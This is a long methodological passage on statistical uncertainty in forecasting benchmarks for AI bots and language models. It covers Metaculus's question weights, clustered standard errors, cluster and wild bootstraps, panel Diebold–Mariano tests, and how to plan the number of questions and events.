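### How the weights changed the leaderboard

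On 22 September 2024, during the tournament, Metaculus compared its leaderboard with and without the weights. The ranking used peer scores, which compare a forecaster's log score with those of the other participants, so that 0 is average. With the weights, one of Metaculus's own bots, mf-bot-1, rose from 13th to 6th. It had scored below −25 on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, and the weighting reduced their combined weight from 3 to 1.5. Another bot, RyansAGI, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than a hundred questions.

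These changes show that the ranking was fragile, but not that the weighted version was more accurate. A better test would compare how accurately each version predicts the bots' scores on later questions.

Metaculus expected the two leaderboards to converge as the number of questions grew. They will converge only if a bot is equally good at grouped and ungrouped questions, and there is some reason to doubt this. On the cryptocurrency questions and others like them, the probabilities of the two narrower outcomes should add up to the probability of the broader one. Their sum averaged 1.24 times the broader probability for the team of top bots and 1.02 times for the professional forecasters. A bot that handles such groups badly will rank higher when those groups have less weight, however many questions there are.

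The weights mattered much less in a later tournament, held in early 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, removing them left the same ten bots at the top and only swapped 8th and 10th place. Since early 2025, Metaculus has stopped splitting most numerical questions into ladders and instead asks for a full probability distribution, which receives one score. The comparison is also less demanding than the one in 2024, because it covers only the top ten, and the large changes in 2024 involved bots that started outside the top ten.

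### Changing the score and changing the precision

Weights change both the average score, by giving some questions less influence, and the precision that the analyst claims for it. Metaculus uses the sum of the weights as the number of questions when it calculates confidence intervals with a weighted t-test. Metaculus reports that for the 280 questions that only bots answered in the last quarter of 2024, the highest sum of weights for any leading bot was 237.6.

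The sum of the weights is exactly the right number when every weight is the inverse of its cluster's design effect. Let D be the design effect of the cluster that contains a question. If all the questions in a cluster have the same weight, then:

variance of the weighted average = σ² × (sum of w²D) / (sum of w)²

When w = 1/D, each term w²D equals w, so the numerator becomes the sum of the weights and the variance is σ² divided by that sum. These weights also give the most precise average if the forecaster's expected score is the same in every cluster.

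Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions, of which 40 stand alone and 60 form 20 groups of three, with ρ = 0.5 within each group. An analyst who ignores the grouping will claim a sample size of 100, but the equally weighted average is only as precise as an average over 62.5 independent questions. Giving each grouped question a weight of 0.5 raises the effective sample size to 70. This gain of 7.5 is much smaller than the correction from 100 to 62.5, so an evaluator can reasonably keep the plain average and report a wider error bar based on 62.5 questions.

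Kish also devised a formula for the effective size of weighted data, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example it gives 70² / 55, or 89. The formula accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights when the observations are independent, so it is correct here only if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5, the correct figure is the sum of the weights, 70. If ρ is 1, the weighted average is only as precise as an average over 58 independent questions, fewer than either method gives. Halving every weight halves the sum but leaves Kish's figure unchanged, so the sum can serve as an effective sample size only if an independent question has a weight of 1.

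Metaculus acknowledges that its weights do not capture the full covariance between questions. Common shocks are the most serious omission. If scores in different clusters were also correlated at 0.05, the effective sample size in this example would fall from 70 to about 16, and no choice of weights could raise it above 20.

### Averaging within an event first

Prophet Arena uses a simpler method. Yang and colleagues average the Brier scores of the markets in each event, then average across events. Their 1,367 events contain 72,136 markets, about 53 per event, so without this step the events with the most markets would dominate the result. Each market in an event with m markets gets a weight of 1/m, which is right if ρ is 1.

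The earlier example in which a presidential election accounts for 165 of the 300 questions shows how the methods compare.

| Method | Election's share of the average | Sum of weights | Kish's effective size | Actual effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55% | 300 | 300 | 10 |
| Metaculus's formula for groups | 18% | 41 | 193 | 28 |
| Averaging within events | 10% | 10 | 165 | 29 |

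Both alternatives make the average almost three times as informative, because the election no longer determines most of it. However, the sum of the weights overstates the effective sample size under Metaculus's formula and understates it under event averaging. An analyst who averages within events can instead calculate the standard error from the spread of the ten event averages, which doesn't require guessing ρ.

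Averaging scores within each event makes a disagreement about the winner count for much less in contests with many candidates, even though every event has the same nominal weight. Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual winner a 20% chance and another gives it 10%. The first forecaster's Brier score on that market is better by 0.17. The event scores also differ by 0.17 if the event has only one market, but if it has 30, this market contributes less than 0.006 to the difference. Evaluators can instead add up the scores within such a contest, although the largest contests may then dominate again.

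A report can weight questions differently for different measures. Yang and colleagues average the return from betting on a model's forecasts over markets rather than events. A model's rank on betting returns may therefore depend heavily on a few events with many markets, though its rank on Brier score does not. The choice of events also matters, since 76% of them were about sport, but Yang and colleagues found similar patterns of performance with a more balanced mix of subjects.

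Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) average within questions in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, their study of combined forecasts on ForecastBench, so the four parts of a combination question count as one question in the Brier score. For their main results, however, they split the individual parts at random between a training set and a test set, so a model combination could be tuned on some parts of a question and tested on the others. In their analysis by subject, they kept the parts of each question together. An evaluator who wants to test performance on new events should go further and keep whole clusters of related questions together.

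### Choosing unrelated questions

Organisers can also avoid related questions from the start. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes how the organisers hand-picked 100 of the 424 bot questions from the first quarter of 2025 for the professional forecasters, looking for diverse themes and trying to avoid correlated resolutions. Every question in the comparison between bots and professionals then had a weight of 1, while some bot-only questions had lower weights.

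Hand selection keeps the average easy to understand, but it leaves out most available questions and lets the organisers' judgement influence the mix. In the previous quarter, for example, Metaculus had chosen slightly harder and more uncertain questions for the professionals.

It is also hard to confirm that the selection worked. On the 96 questions that counted, the bots scored −17.7 against the professionals, with a 95% interval from −28.3 to −7.0. The interval would reach zero if the design effect were about 2.8. After careful selection, correlation within small clusters is unlikely to produce a design effect that large. But an average correlation of only 0.02 between all pairs of score differences would, and nobody can rule that out by reading the questions.

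By the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had switched to random sampling, with some constraints to spread out the schedule, but still gave every question in the professional set a weight of 1. A random sample represents the full set of questions better than a hand-picked one does, and it includes fewer related questions from each group. When organisers keep about a quarter of the questions, a question that had two related questions in the full set has about 0.5 left on average. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect in a set made up entirely of such groups falls from 2 to about 1.3. Weights of 1 would then make the error bars about 12% too narrow.

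## Putting an error bar on a score or on the gap between two forecasters

Once an analyst has grouped the questions, they can estimate the error bar from the scores, without guessing ρ. Methods for doing this differ in which scores they treat as independent, and in a small dataset that choice can determine whether one forecaster appears better than another.

Suppose forecasters A and B answer twelve questions about four events. Each event has one question that resolves at the end of October, one in November and one in December. The table gives the paired score difference for each question, A's Brier score minus B's, so negative numbers favour A. The brackets show A's probability, then B's.

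| Event | Resolution | October | November | December | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds | yes | −0.24 (0.5, 0.3) | −0.16 (0.7, 0.5) | −0.08 (0.9, 0.7) | −0.16 |
| Port strike | no | −0.21 (0.2, 0.5) | −0.12 (0.2, 0.4) | −0.03 (0.1, 0.2) | −0.12 |
| Outbreak spreads | no | −0.15 (0.1, 0.4) | −0.09 (0.4, 0.5) | 0.00 (0.3, 0.3) | −0.08 |
| Coalition survives | yes | −0.05 (0.8, 0.7) | 0.05 (0.7, 0.8) | 0.12 (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 |
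| Average | | −0.1625 | −0.08 | 0.0025 | −0.08 |

### Comparing the forecasters question by question

A's average Brier score is 0.0825 and B's is 0.1625, a gap of −0.08. The crudest way to put an error bar on the gap is to combine the standard errors of the two averages, 0.022 for A and 0.038 for B, as if the forecasters had answered different questions. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, 0.044. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 combined standard errors, or −0.17 to 0.01. It includes zero, so the data seem too weak to separate A from B.

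This calculation does not account for both forecasters finding the same questions hard. Their scores have a correlation of 0.60, and subtracting one from the other on each question removes much of the variation they share. The twelve differences have a standard deviation of 0.105. Dividing by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of 0.030 and an interval from −0.14 to −0.02, which excludes zero.

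In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two language models answer the same questions, because it narrows the interval without requiring more data. The gain can be large in forecasting. For *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. On questions that resolved after the main training cutoff, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, pairing removes 62% of the variance of the gap if the two models' scores are equally variable.

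A language model may also give a different probability each time it runs. Miller advises averaging the scores from repeated runs on each question before calculating the standard error. Treating ten runs on twelve questions as 120 observations would count the same twelve outcomes ten times.

### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists developed the cluster-robust standard error to account for correlation within clusters. Miller introduced it to language-model evaluation in 2024, for benchmarks that contain several questions about one passage or the same problem in many languages. The calculation for a paired comparison has four steps.

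1. Subtract the overall average, −0.08, from each of the twelve differences.
2. Add up the results within each event. The totals are −0.24 for the ceasefire, −0.12 for the strike, 0 for the outbreak and 0.36 for the coalition.
3. Square the four totals and add them, which gives 0.2016.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions: 0.449 / 12 = 0.037.

In symbols, where d is a paired score difference, d̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions:

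standard error = (1/n) × √[ sum over clusters of (sum within the cluster of (d − d̄))² ]

Deviations within an event that have the same sign make the squared total larger than the sum of their separate squares, while deviations with opposite signs offset one another before squaring and contribute little. To put an error bar on one forecaster's score, the analyst follows the same steps with that forecaster's Brier score in place of d.

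The formula allows clusters of any size and any pattern of correlation within them. It assumes that there are many events, drawn independently from a larger population.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That ratio implies a design effect of 9.3, so the questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. These benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, so Miller could safely use the multiplier of 1.96, but a forecasting evaluation may have only a handful of events, which may be too few for that multiplier.

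### Resampling whole events

To estimate how much an average would vary, the bootstrap draws many new datasets from the existing one. The ordinary version draws twelve questions at random with replacement for each dataset, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. In the example, the averages of these datasets have a standard deviation of 0.029, about the same as the ordinary paired standard error, because drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent.

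A cluster bootstrap instead draws four events and keeps all three questions from each. One draw might contain the ceasefire twice, the strike once and the coalition once, for an average of −0.10. With four events there are only 256 equally likely draws, so we can list them all. Their averages have a standard deviation of 0.037, which matches the clustered formula, and the middle 95% run from −0.14 to 0.00.

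The two methods make the same assumptions, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics whose standard errors have no convenient formula, such as a percentage improvement over a baseline or a forecaster's rank.

Many evaluators still resample single questions. Li and colleagues did so when they reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, with an interval that excluded zero. They had sampled their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000, which breaks up most clusters. However, 178 of the roughly 1,500 questions behind this comparison were about cryptocurrencies, and many of those could depend on the same few prices. The gap is so small that the interval might include zero if they resampled by event.

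### Why a few events give intervals that are too narrow

With a clustered standard error of 0.037 and a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for the example is −0.15 to −0.01. It still excludes zero, although it is based on four events, one of which went against A.

The standard error is too small partly because the formula measures deviations from the average of these same four events, which lies closer to them than the true average does. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is too low by a factor of (G − 1)/G, so with four events it is a quarter too low. Correcting for this raises the standard error to 0.043.

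The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is right only when the standard error is known precisely. A standard error estimated from four events could easily be half or twice the true value. The t-distribution allows for this, and with four clusters its multiplier is 3.18. Together, the two corrections widen the interval to between −0.22 and 0.06.

If the event averages follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how often the uncorrected interval would contain the true gap.

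| Number of equal clusters | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 94% |

The corrected interval is the same as the one from an ordinary t-test on the four event averages. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) adapts this test to forecast comparisons, building on work by Ibragimov and Müller. At the 5% significance level, the test is valid with as few as two clusters, even if some averages are noisier than others. It requires the averages to be independent and approximately normal, and an event with one all-or-nothing outcome can easily violate the normality condition.

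Another repair is the wild cluster bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates datasets on the assumption that the forecasters are equally good. Each simulated dataset contains all four events, but for each event the analyst flips the signs of all the differences together with probability one half. The analyst then recalculates the gap in each dataset and divides it by its clustered standard error. These simulated ratios replace 1.96 as the standard of comparison for the actual ratio. The standard error is biased downward in the simulated datasets as well as in the real one, so the bias largely cancels out.

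Four events allow only 16 patterns of signs. In the example, four of these give a ratio at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 0.25. Even if all four events had favoured A, the p-value would have been 2/16, or 0.125. Getting a p-value below 0.05 with this test takes at least six events, all favouring the same forecaster.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, predicted which brands Google's Gemini would name in reply to buyers' questions. One wave of data collection produced 648 scored outcomes, but they fell into nine clusters, each a family of questions translated into several languages and asked repeatedly. The forecasts beat the baselines in all nine families, and a sign-flip test on the families gave a p-value of 2/512, or 0.0039. Żatuchin, who works for a company in this market, also bootstrapped the families to obtain intervals and acknowledged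 that they are approximate with so few clusters.

Analysts should check how their software treats ties. The sign-flipping test that Qu and colleagues describe counts only patterns strictly more extreme than the observed one. If all four events favor the same forecaster, no pattern is more extreme, so the p-value is zero, even though two equally good forecasters would produce such a result one time in eight.

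None of these corrections can add events that are missing from the data. Qiu points out that small-sample adjustments, including the wild cluster bootstrap, still rely on the clusters in the analysed sample. If that sample happens to contain no upsets, the bootstrap's sign flips cannot make up for their absence.

The standard error cannot be estimated from a single cluster. The deviations from the average always add up to zero, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. The cluster bootstrap draws the same event every time, so its interval has zero width. Adding a thousand questions about that event would not change either result, because they provide no information about how much events differ from one another.

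### When questions share a date as well as an event

A's advantage in the example shrinks from October to December on all four events. This could be chance, or a common shock may have helped B on every event at the end of the year. Clustering by event doesn't account for a common shock, because it treats the December questions on the ceasefire and the strike as independent.

Two-way clustering allows for both kinds of tie. The analyst calculates the variance of the gap three times:

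- clustered by event, 0.00140;
- clustered by month, 0.00151;
- clustered by the combination of event and month, 0.00085, which here means no clustering, since each combination has only one question.

Adding the variance clustered by event to the variance clustered by month counts the part from questions that share both twice, so the analyst subtracts that part once. The resulting variance is 0.00206, which gives a standard error of 0.045. Two-way clustering assumes that questions with neither an event nor a date in common are uncorrelated. It also needs many events and many dates. With few of either, the subtraction can produce a negative variance.

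The assumption fails if a shock lasts. For example, a market crash in late October can affect November's questions about other events. A block bootstrap handles this by drawing blocks of consecutive dates, keeping all the questions from each date. It assumes that separate blocks are independent, so a block has to be much longer than a shock lasts or a question stays open. Longer blocks mean fewer of them, which brings back the problem of few clusters.

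Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, show how much the choice of block can change the interval. They tested whether official market notices, read by a language model, improve forecasts of price spikes in Australia. Their final test had 30,720 forecasts over 64 days for each time horizon, but only five spikes, on three days. For forecasts of the next 24 hours, the notices improved the Brier score by 0.37%. Resampling single days gave an interval from −3.78% to 2.27%. Because the 24-hour windows overlapped from one day to the next, the main analysis resampled three-day blocks instead, which gave an interval from −9.74% to 1.39%.

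All the outcomes that resolved yes fell in two of the 22 blocks. The model with notices did better in those two blocks and worse over the other 20 combined. About 12% of resamples would contain neither of those two blocks, and these resamples probably produce the lower end of the interval. Lin and colleagues warn against reading the intervals as ordinary sampling intervals, because so few blocks are informative.

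Economists have long compared forecasts over time with the Diebold–Mariano test. It divides the average score difference between two forecasters by a standard error that includes the covariances between nearby dates. The Newey–West estimator, a common choice for this standard error, gives the covariances less weight as the dates get further apart and ignores them beyond a chosen lag. The test assumes that the series is long and that score differences become less dependent as the time between them grows. Diebold, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test was designed to compare forecasts, not models. A significant result for an AI system is therefore evidence about the forecasts it made, and a claim about the underlying model needs further argument.

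Qu and colleagues extend the test to panels, in which each date has many forecasts.

1. Average the score differences across all the questions on each date.
2. Average these date averages over time.
3. Divide by a standard error calculated from the series of date averages, with the Newey–West correction for nearby dates.

The test uses only one average per date, so questions on the same date can be correlated in any way, including through a shock that affects them all. The test does need many dates and weak dependence between distant ones. An event whose questions resolve over several months creates dependence between dates, and the lag must be long enough to cover that dependence.

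Another approach is to model the shocks. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) assumes that a few common factors, such as a global financial crisis, affect the score differences of all countries to varying degrees. It also offers a version for when the number of factors is unknown. Qu and colleagues avoid specifying factors. In their simulations, many panel tests rejected equal accuracy too often when forecast errors were correlated across countries or over time.

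They also compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of economic growth with private-sector forecasts from 1990 to 2019. The two were mostly indistinguishable, but the IMF's were relatively more accurate at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008. The data cover many countries but only 30 years, so a single crisis can contribute much of the evidence.

The example has only three dates, too few for Newey–West, but a t-test on the monthly averages follows the same principle.

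| Method | What it treats as independent | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Questions, and the two forecasters' scores | 0.044 | −0.17 to 0.01 |
| Paired | Questions | 0.030 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Clustered by event, multiplier 1.96 | Events | 0.037 | −0.15 to −0.01 |
| Bootstrap of whole events | Events | 0.037 | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| t-test on event averages | Events | 0.043 | −0.22 to 0.06 |
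| Two-way clustering, multiplier 1.96 | Questions that share neither event nor month | 0.045 | −0.17 to 0.01 |
| t-test on monthly averages | Months | 0.048 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

These data do not support the claim that A is the better forecaster. The two intervals that clearly exclude zero either ignore the grouping of questions by event or use a multiplier meant for a much larger number of events.

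### Testing the intervals against known answers

Researchers can rarely check whether an interval from a real evaluation contains the true value. Qiu therefore treated a large pool of already scored problems as the whole population, drew small evaluations from it, and checked how often each interval contained the pool's average. The problems were in maths and coding, not forecasting, so the study tests the statistical methods but cannot be used to estimate how strongly forecasting questions are correlated.

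The maths problems came from GSM-Symbolic templates. A small mathematics model answered each problem 64 times. Every simulated evaluation had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates varied. Qiu drew 1,000 evaluations for each number of templates.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
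|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, the ordinary intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 0.85, which is still too low. The ten templates were divided among three levels of difficulty, so the bootstrap had only three or four templates to draw from at each level.

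Qiu then tested whether data from outside the evaluation could supply the missing information. In each of 20 random splits, Qiu used templates from 15 of the original school questions as pilot data and held out the other 85 questions for testing. The median prediction from the pilot data was that evaluations with ten templates would have 3.49 times the standard deviation of evaluations with a hundred. The median measured ratio was 3.52.

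The simple design-effect formula predicted a ratio of only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The evaluations with a hundred templates used a large share of the pool, including 30 of the 40 held-out templates at one level of difficulty, so they shared many templates and their results varied less than the formula predicts. The accurate prediction accounted for the size of the pool.

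However, 2.77 is the right factor for the interval, because the ordinary standard error also assumes an unlimited supply. Multiplying a standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the true 9.2. On the held-out problems, this correction raised coverage from 0.54 to 0.93. With a pilot of only six questions, coverage still rose to 0.90.

For the coding tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated ρ from ten earlier AI submissions and tested it on 119 others. Each evaluation had 40 tasks. Resampling whole software projects gave coverage of 0.91 when the tasks came from eight projects, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one project, the ordinary interval still had coverage of 0.83 because tasks from the same project were only weakly correlated. A cluster bootstrap can therefore be worse than ignoring the clusters when there are very few of them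 and ρ is low. Widening the ordinary interval using the ρ from the earlier submissions gave coverage of 0.94 to 0.95.

The correction did not work when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Coverage with ten templates then reached only 0.76. Qiu also showed that the formula can fit well for the wrong reason. In MATH-500, another set of maths problems, grouping by subject and difficulty produced a high ρ, but the excess variation disappeared once every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

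To use this method in forecasting, an evaluator would estimate ρ from a pilot made up of earlier rounds and use it to widen the ordinary interval in a new one. The pilot has to contain different events, because scores from other forecasters on the same three wars and two elections would still cover only five events. If the aim is to compare two forecasters, the pilot should also use paired score differences. Qiu's pilot and test problems came from the same fixed pool, but a new quarter may bring a kind of shock that no earlier round contained, so coverage in forecasting could well be lower than 0.93.

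### Metaculus's weighted tests

In 2024, Metaculus proposed two tests for comparing bots with professional forecasters. Both tests use its question weights and a head-to-head score, which is the peer score two forecasters would get if they were the only participants. The weighted t-test calculates a standard error by dividing the weighted standard deviation of these scores by the square root of the sum of the weights. The multiplier for the standard error comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the sum of the weights minus one.

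In the example, Metaculus's formula for groups of three gives every question a weight of 0.5, so the twelve questions count as six. The standard error is 0.105 / √6, or 0.043, and the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.03. This standard error matches the one from the event averages only because the design effect in these data happens to be about 2. Shuffling the twelve differences among the four events would change the clustered standard error but not Metaculus's, so Metaculus's test depends entirely on the weights being right.

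As a check, Metaculus ran a weighted bootstrap, which draws single questions with probabilities proportional to their weights. The number of draws equals the sum of the weights. Metaculus expected the bootstrap to be more cautious than the t-test, because the scores had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. But the bootstrap gave a narrower interval for its bot mf-bot-3, −8 to 20, compared with −14 to 28 from the t-test. It also found nine bots significantly worse than the professionals, one more than the t-test found.

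The bootstrap interval is narrower partly because the method treats the observed scores as the whole population and so ignores error in their estimated spread. With 47 weighted questions, the most that any bot had at the time, this should make the t-test's interval only about 4% wider, but the actual difference was 50%. A few extreme scores may explain some of the rest, since they can increase the standard deviation by more than they widen the middle 95% of resampled averages.

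Another bot, SynapseSeer, had only five weighted questions, and its intervals were −115 to 130 from the t-test and −4 to 10 from the bootstrap. With five questions, the t-test interval should be about 60% wider than the bootstrap interval, but it was about 17 times as wide. A t-test interval that wide requires at least one extreme score, which should have widened the bootstrap interval too, because even a question with a weight of 0.4 would appear in about a third of the resamples. The two calculations probably differed in a way Metaculus did not describe.

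Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method because it was more conservative, especially in small samples, and that choice is sound. Metaculus also drew confidence from the broad agreement between the two tests in larger samples. That agreement is reassuring about extreme scores but not about correlation, because both tests use the same weights and neither keeps related questions together.

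One misjudgement about the sun's activity could spoil the forecasts on all three geomagnetic storm questions. But with a weight of 0.5 each and 47 draws, all three would appear together in only about 6% of resamples. Most resamples would contain one or two of them, as if a forecaster could be unlucky about one storm question and lucky about the next. Using fewer draws widens the interval by a fixed amount, whether or not the three scores moved together. Drawing the storm questions as a single group would make the widening depend on the scores.

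## Planning how many questions and how many separate events to use

Organisers can estimate in advance how small a gap between two forecasters their evaluation could detect. Correct error bars can also show that an evaluation was too small, but only after the questions have resolved. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a statistically significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means missing such a gap one time in five.

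When a question set is small, the worse forecaster often scores better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation of 50-question tournaments in which a forecaster whose probabilities contained random noise beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the gap in average Brier score that the organisers want to detect, and σ the standard deviation of the paired score differences. With n independent questions, a two-sided test at the 5% level counts the observed gap as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors (σ/√n) from zero. The observed gap also varies around δ, and it passes that threshold 80% of the time only if δ is a further 0.84 standard errors out. So δ must equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n, and multiplying by the design effect to allow for correlation, gives:

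n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ²/δ²) × design effect

The squared term in brackets is about 7.85. For a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives 1,766 independent questions, or 7,064 correlated questions if the design effect is 4.

| Gap in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions with a design effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 283 |
| 0.02 | 442 | 1,766 |
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 7,064 |
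| 0.005 | 7,064 | 28,256 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed, so organisers should decide early which gaps matter. In Lu's results, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.135, o3-pro scored 0.139 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.154. A few hundred independent questions could be enough to detect a gap like the one between o3 and GPT-4.1, but detecting the gap between o3 and o3-pro would take about 15,000 at the same standard deviation.

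When the question set is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power, which is 2.80σ divided by the square root of the effective sample size. The earlier set of 300 questions about ten events was worth about 31 independent ones. With σ = 0.15, it could detect a gap of 0.075, whereas 300 independent questions could detect 0.024. With only ten events, the smallest detectable gap is larger than 0.075, because using the t-distribution raises the required sample size by just over a quarter.

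Comparing more than two forecasters also takes more questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 into a forecasting team, on 100 Polymarket questions. No difference between any two teams remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Five teams make ten pairs, so the level falls from 5% to 0.5% and the required number of questions rises by 70%. With σ = 0.15, 100 independent questions could detect only gaps of about 0.055 or more. The true σ may have been smaller, since every team used the same model, but a null result from a study this size is weak evidence that the teams were equally good.

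### Finding a realistic standard deviation

The required sample size is proportional to the square of σ, so a poor guess at σ can make the planned sample much too small or too large. Lu reports a standard error of 0.0097 for o3's average score on 334 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 for a single forecaster's scores. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared errors. If two models with o3's standard deviation had that correlation, their paired differences would have a standard deviation of 0.18 × √(2 × 0.38), or about 0.15.

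The assumed value of 0.15 is therefore realistic for good models, but not for all models. Lu's standard errors imply standard deviations of up to 0.26 for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. For two models with that standard deviation, the paired differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 4,150 independent questions. Because σ depends on how much the forecasters disagree, it is better to measure it in a pilot with the forecasters of interest than to take it from another study.

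If the forecasts on a question are p and q and the true probability of a yes is one half, the standard deviation of the paired difference is |p − q|. It is smaller when the outcome is more predictable.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this relationship to plan a benchmark that compares AI agents' Brier scores on Polymarket questions with the market price's Brier score. They assume that outcomes are coin flips and that an agent's forecast is always 15 percentage points from the price, which gives σ = 0.15. They use a one-sided test because they want to know only whether an agent beats the market, and this lowers the multiplier from 7.85 to 6.18.

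| Agent's true lead over the market | Predictions needed | Rounds of seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |

The planned evaluation has 50 rounds, enough to detect a lead of 0.02. In a simulation of those rounds, the three best agents led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the leads was significant. These agents were invented for the simulation, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

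The calculation assumes a 15-point disagreement with the market however small the lead is, so it may overstate how hard small leads are to detect. If an agent knows the true probabilities, its expected lead on a question is the square of its disagreement with the market. A lead of 0.01 then means a disagreement of 10 points and a σ of at most 0.10, so about 620 predictions are enough. An agent that needs 1,392 predictions to show the same lead often departs from the market in the wrong direction.

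Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose increasing power by scoring only questions on which an agent disagrees meaningfully with the market. This would reduce the number of questions scored but add little power. Where the agent agrees with the market, the paired difference is zero however the question resolves, so dropping those questions raises the average lead and its standard error by about the same proportion.

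They also acknowledge that the sample-size formula assumes independence, which several markets on one election would violate. Their rounds use the most heavily traded and trending markets, so markets in the same round are more likely to depend on the same news story. If the paired differences in a round had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.2, and detecting a lead of 0.02 would take 110 rounds instead of 50. Their planned significance test is safer than the formula because it treats each round's average as one observation, which allows for any correlation within a round, though not between rounds.

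### Dividing a budget between events and questions

An organiser who needs more precision can add questions about the events already in the set or find new events. Adding a question usually takes less work, because a new event may require background research, and human forecasters must learn an unfamiliar subject before they can give a sensible probability.

Suppose each event costs C to set up and each question about it costs c. With k events and m questions per event, the total cost is k(C + mc). As before, the variance of the average gap is (σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Multiplying the cost by the variance removes k, so the best m is the same for any budget:

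cost × variance = σ² × [Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + mcρ + C(1 − ρ)/m]

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m because extra questions on the same event are partly redundant. The other falls because the cost of setting up the event is spread over more questions. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best number of questions per event = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If an event costs ten times as much as a question and ρ = 0.3, this is √23.3, or about five. The table shows five ways to reach the precision of 1,766 independent questions, with costs in multiples of the cost of one question.

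| Questions per event | Events | Total questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,766 | 1,766 | 19,426 |
| 2 | 1,148 | 2,296 | 13,775 |
| 5 | 777 | 3,885 | 11,656 |
| 10 | 653 | 6,534 | 13,068 |
| 30 | 571 | 17,130 | 22,840 |

The plan with thirty questions per event has nearly ten times as many questions as the plan with one per event, but it is no more precise and costs more.

Using anywhere from three to eight questions per event keeps the cost within 6% of the minimum. This leeway helps because ρ is hard to estimate. Across the earlier range of estimates from ten events, 0.10 to 0.49, the formula would recommend between three and ten questions per event, and either extreme would raise the cost by at most about 10%. An error in ρ has a much larger effect on the total number of questions needed, so organisers should be more cautious about that number.

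The best number of questions per event changes more when costs are very different. If software generates and resolves questions so cheaply that a new event costs no more than a new question, the best number is about 1.5 when ρ = 0.3, so most events should have one or two questions. If ρ = 0.05 and an event costs ten times as much as a question, the best number is about 14.

Sometimes no new events are available, and when they are, a common shock limits how much they help. If the shock gives every pair of score differences a correlation of just 0.01, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100. With σ = 0.15, a gap smaller than 0.042 then cannot be detected with 80% power in that period, however many questions and events are added.

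### Why judging presidential forecasts could take decades

US presidential elections are an extreme case, because they happen only every four years and a larger budget cannot add more. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They deliberately made the task easier than it is in reality.

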